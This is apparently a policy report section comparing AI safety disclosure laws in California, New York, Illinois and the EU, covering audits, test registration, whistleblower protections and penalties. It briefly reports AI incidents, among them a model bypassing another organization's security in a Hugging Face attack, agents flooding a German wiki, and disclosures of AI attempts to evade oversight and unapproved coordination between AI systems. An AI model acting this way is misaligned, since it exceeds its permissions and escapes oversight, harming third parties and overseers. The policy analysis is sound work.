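In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against, to models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering smaller competitors.

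The proposed wording fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would probably leave out some of OpenAI's other cases. The agents that flooded the German wiki may not have exposed any confidential information. The cryptocurrency wallet's details were already public when the model used them, so it is doubtful that the model bypassed any security.

OpenAI's own disclosure policy is broader. It covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. But the policy is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or stop publishing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and called for broader laws.

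Extending SB 53 wouldn't by itself give the public much more information. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, once a year from 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to report and can protect details that would help attackers. The FDA publishes individual reports with patients' identities removed. California could publish the date, the type of harm and the model involved for each incident, and withhold the technical details until the developer had fixed the flaw.

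## What the law makes developers publish, and who can verify it

California and the European Union require AI companies to report on a model's safety when they release it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws requires anything like the harm table on the trial registry.

### What each law requires at release

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When such a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can put all this in a system card.

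The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act.

The state columns below follow *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in the AGORA database of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the version the state senate passed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's description of the signed act matches that text on audit reports and machine-readable format.

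| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and results | Same | Same | Full report with all relevant test results and the reasons for release |
| Timing | By release | By release | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Recipient | The public | The public | The public | The Commission's AI Office |
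| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Counts and denominators | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not named, but the company must explain how it scored each test |
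| Fixed format | No | No | Machine-readable, with no fixed fields | Fixed list of topics, with no fixed fields |
| Access to test records | No | No | For an auditor | Random samples for the AI Office |

The state laws cover only catastrophic risks, so they would not have required Anthropic to publish its finding about self-harm conversations. Even for weapons and cyberattacks, a company could write that it ran twelve tests and judged the risk acceptable, without giving any scores. The laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might cover a summary that left out the worst result, but the laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

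Illinois wants machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software will be able to collect them more easily, but companies still won't have to fill in the same fields, and a file containing only the sentence "the model performed acceptably" would still be machine-readable.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies it covers. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. Late changes to the California bill lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the state Legislature.

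Another late change made some risk assessments confidential. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York and Illinois have the same rule. The public won't see these summaries, although several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies.

### The EU's model report

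The EU report is much closer to a clinical study report than anything the states require is. A company that signs the code must describe how it built and scored its tests, and compare the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where they exist. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. It must name foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found that every card they graded lacked something similar.

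The company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A regulator can use five samples to see what a test looks like, and perhaps that its questions are too easy, but not to confirm a failure rate. If 1% of runs failed, five samples would have about a 5% chance of including a failure. The AI Office can ask for more, and it would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

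The company must also update the report when its case for release weakens, and usually every six months for its most capable models. Each update must include a log of what changed. The AI Office gets every version without redactions, except those that national security laws require. Outsiders may never see the full report, because the company can send it through a secure channel.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. A regulator with those powers and enough skilled staff could check a developer's claims much as the FDA checks a drug company's.

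### Disagreement over disclosure laws

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, calls SB 53 "a critical first step". They say the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because companies have most of the expertise, and lets government bodies check the results. Lawmakers can then use the resulting evidence to inform later laws. The report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

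SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The state receives summaries and incident reports, but the act gives it no express right to see the tests behind them. The report discloses that its contributors have some stake in the subject. One now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project works at OpenAI.

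Other critics think a duty to disclose is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred New York's original bill, which required companies to adopt reasonable safeguards and avoid releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since replaced that text with one close to California's.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, argues against requiring government approval of new models, which Lyons expects to do little for security and to harm innovation and competition. Most of this argument doesn't apply to a rule that only required companies to publish their test counts, because such a rule would block no release. The cost of compliance could still burden small firms, which is a reason to keep a revenue threshold like the one in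 the state laws.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development so that models can't get around internal controls. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. The requested changes would leave release reports as they are, without adding a score or a denominator to a system card.

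### Registering tests in advance

The last column of the harm table depends on a list of planned tests that the developer sets in advance. If the list also included the number of runs, the grader and the result that would count as a warning, anyone could compare it with the system card and spot a missing test, a new grader or a warning threshold that the developer changed after the score came in.

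None of the four laws requires such a list. The EU code requires companies to report all relevant results, but the AI Office has no earlier list to check them against, so it largely has to take a company's word that nothing is missing.

Some plans are too sensitive to publish because they might contain hazardous questions or questions that a rival could train on. A company could instead publish a hash of the plan, like the ones that Replicate uses to label models. Readers couldn't work out the questions from the hash, but an evaluator who later sees the plan could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. An outside body would have to number the hashes as they arrive. Otherwise a company could publish hashes of five different plans and later produce only the plan that suited its results.

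Registration misses any test that a company tried informally, disliked and never registered. It also achieves little unless somebody compares the published results with the registered plan. The COMPare project found discrepancies in most of the trials it checked, even though each had a protocol or registry entry.

### Giving outsiders access to test records

An evaluator who can read transcripts can catch errors that would not show up in a register, such as harmful answers that the grader passed or failures filed under the wrong heading. This needn't take long, because a small sample can be enough. If a grader passed 10,000 answers and 5% of them were harmful, a random sample of 60 would include at least one harmful answer about 95% of the time. The evaluator has to draw the sample, because a company could pick 60 harmless answers.

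Evaluators also need protection from the companies they examine. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. They agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not disrupting the service or misusing people's data.

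Evaluators miss whatever lies outside the agreed scope of their access. METR and Redwood Research, for example, agreed not to assess OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also hesitate to press for more access. Evaluators also can't find failures in transcripts the company didn't keep.

### Results too dangerous to publish

A company whose model can explain how to make a pathogen has a good reason to withhold the transcript, but much less reason to withhold the number of such responses. The invented harm table gives these counts for biological weapons, with and without safeguards. An attacker might learn from them that the safeguards are worth attacking, but the counts wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

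The state laws let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But a company that only has to publish a summary can leave a finding out without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

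The independent statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend for hazardous results should specify what the reviewers checked, so that readers can rely on it. An example is "We read all 400 answers, found none that gave useful help, and confirmed that the published count matches the records." A vaguer statement, such as "We reviewed the evaluation and support its conclusions," could mean that somebody read a slide deck. The reviewers should also disclose who chose the material and who paid for the review.

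Such a statement would expose a summary that misrepresents a dangerous test, but not a test that the company never sent. Readers also couldn't tell if the reviewers had made a mistake. Having two bodies review the records separately would reduce the risk of an undetected mistake, but more people would see dangerous material.

### Audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, along with other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

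The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and its own safety framework. This check would catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it, and it could settle a dispute like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI. But the act doesn't require the auditor to recount failures or regrade transcripts. If a framework says only that the company will "consider appropriate evaluations", almost any testing would comply.

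Annual audits are also slow compared with the pace of releases. By the time an auditor reports on a model, many customers may have moved on to its successor.

The act tries to keep auditors honest. Neither the auditor nor the company can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses whom to hire next year, and an auditor may not want to lose the work.

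A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's behavior.

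*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a similar approach at the federal level. The government would do most of the checking itself and accredit private verifiers. In the final phase, it would assign each company one verifier for each area of risk.

Other states have considered requiring audits and dropped the idea. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required them only from 2030, to give the audit industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators removed an audit requirement from New York's original bill.

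### Protection for employees who report omissions

Employees are often the only people who know that a result existed. An outside auditor might never have noticed that data had been deleted from the VIGOR manuscript, but a colleague who had seen the earlier draft could have.

California forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors quarterly. The Illinois bill has similar protections. New York's act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts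 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a hidden result might not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors late in the process, although contractors may do some of the testing and grading. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Other California workers can still use the state's general whistleblower law, but it doesn't include SB 53's special procedures.

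The SB 53 protections also depend on what the act makes companies publish. Suppose an employee knows that a model failed 60 of 1,000 weapons tests, but the company describes the results in the model card only as "acceptable". The act doesn't require the count, so leaving it out may not be a violation. The employee would have to argue that the card was misleading or that the danger was serious and specific. If the law required a harm table, a missing or false number would be a clear violation, so reporting it would be much safer.

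Whistleblower protections help most when a company deliberately omits information, but they do little about errors that nobody in the company has noticed, such as a grader that misses harmful answers.

### Do penalties make companies disclose less?

A company that publishes a bad result gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence to use against it, so it might run fewer tests or describe them more vaguely. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries in 2026 make this a practical concern. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly requested documents about safety incidents, including incidents the companies had disclosed themselves.

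The agency is relying on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company can't deceive customers about a test it never mentions, so cautious lawyers may advise disclosing less. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios.

The inquiry doesn't seem to have stopped anyone from disclosing incidents so far. It began in the summer, and OpenAI published four more incidents in October, though nobody outside the company knows what it would have published without the inquiry. A company that stays silent also risks having others reveal an incident first. Outside researchers exposed the takeover of the German wiki before OpenAI disclosed it.

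In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drugmaker GSK, alleging that it had concealed trials of paroxetine in children and teenagers. GSK denied wrongdoing but settled, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post its trial results online. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) later used those postings, among other sources, to examine GSK's diabetes drug Avandia, and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack in patients taking the drug.

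The case also shows why companies worry about disclosure. Publishing the data raised a reasonable alarm, and sales of Avandia fell sharply. The FDA restricted the drug's use in 2010, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after a review of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks.

The FDA requires safety trials before a company can sell a drug, so GSK couldn't have responded by giving them up. AI developers have more freedom, because the state laws set no minimum list of tests and each company writes the framework it must follow. A developer that fears penalties can promise less in the next version. Commitments often weakened between the versions Zhu compared, although the study doesn't link this to fear of penalties.

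An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives could work. Suppose a company thinks a test has a 10% chance of a bad result, and that publishing that result would cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost sales. The expected cost of testing is $20 million. If the law requires the test but the fine for skipping it is $1 million, skipping is cheaper even if the regulator always finds out. If the fine is $600 million, testing is cheaper as long as the regulator would catch more than one in 30 skipped tests.

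This leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is that the company can fix a problem before it hurts anyone and leads to a much larger lawsuit. But it suggests that the objection applies mostly to tests a company is free to skip. If a law required specific tests and set a large fine for missing results, failing to report a result would cost a company more than reporting a bad one. SB 53 already gets part of this right, because it sets no penalty for an honestly reported bad result in itself.

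### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a law that settles these questions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
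- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would license audit organizations, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (July 2026).

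Evaluators inside a company could do the most to check a system card, provided they can read transcripts and choose which ones to examine. But they wouldn't arrive soon, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028.
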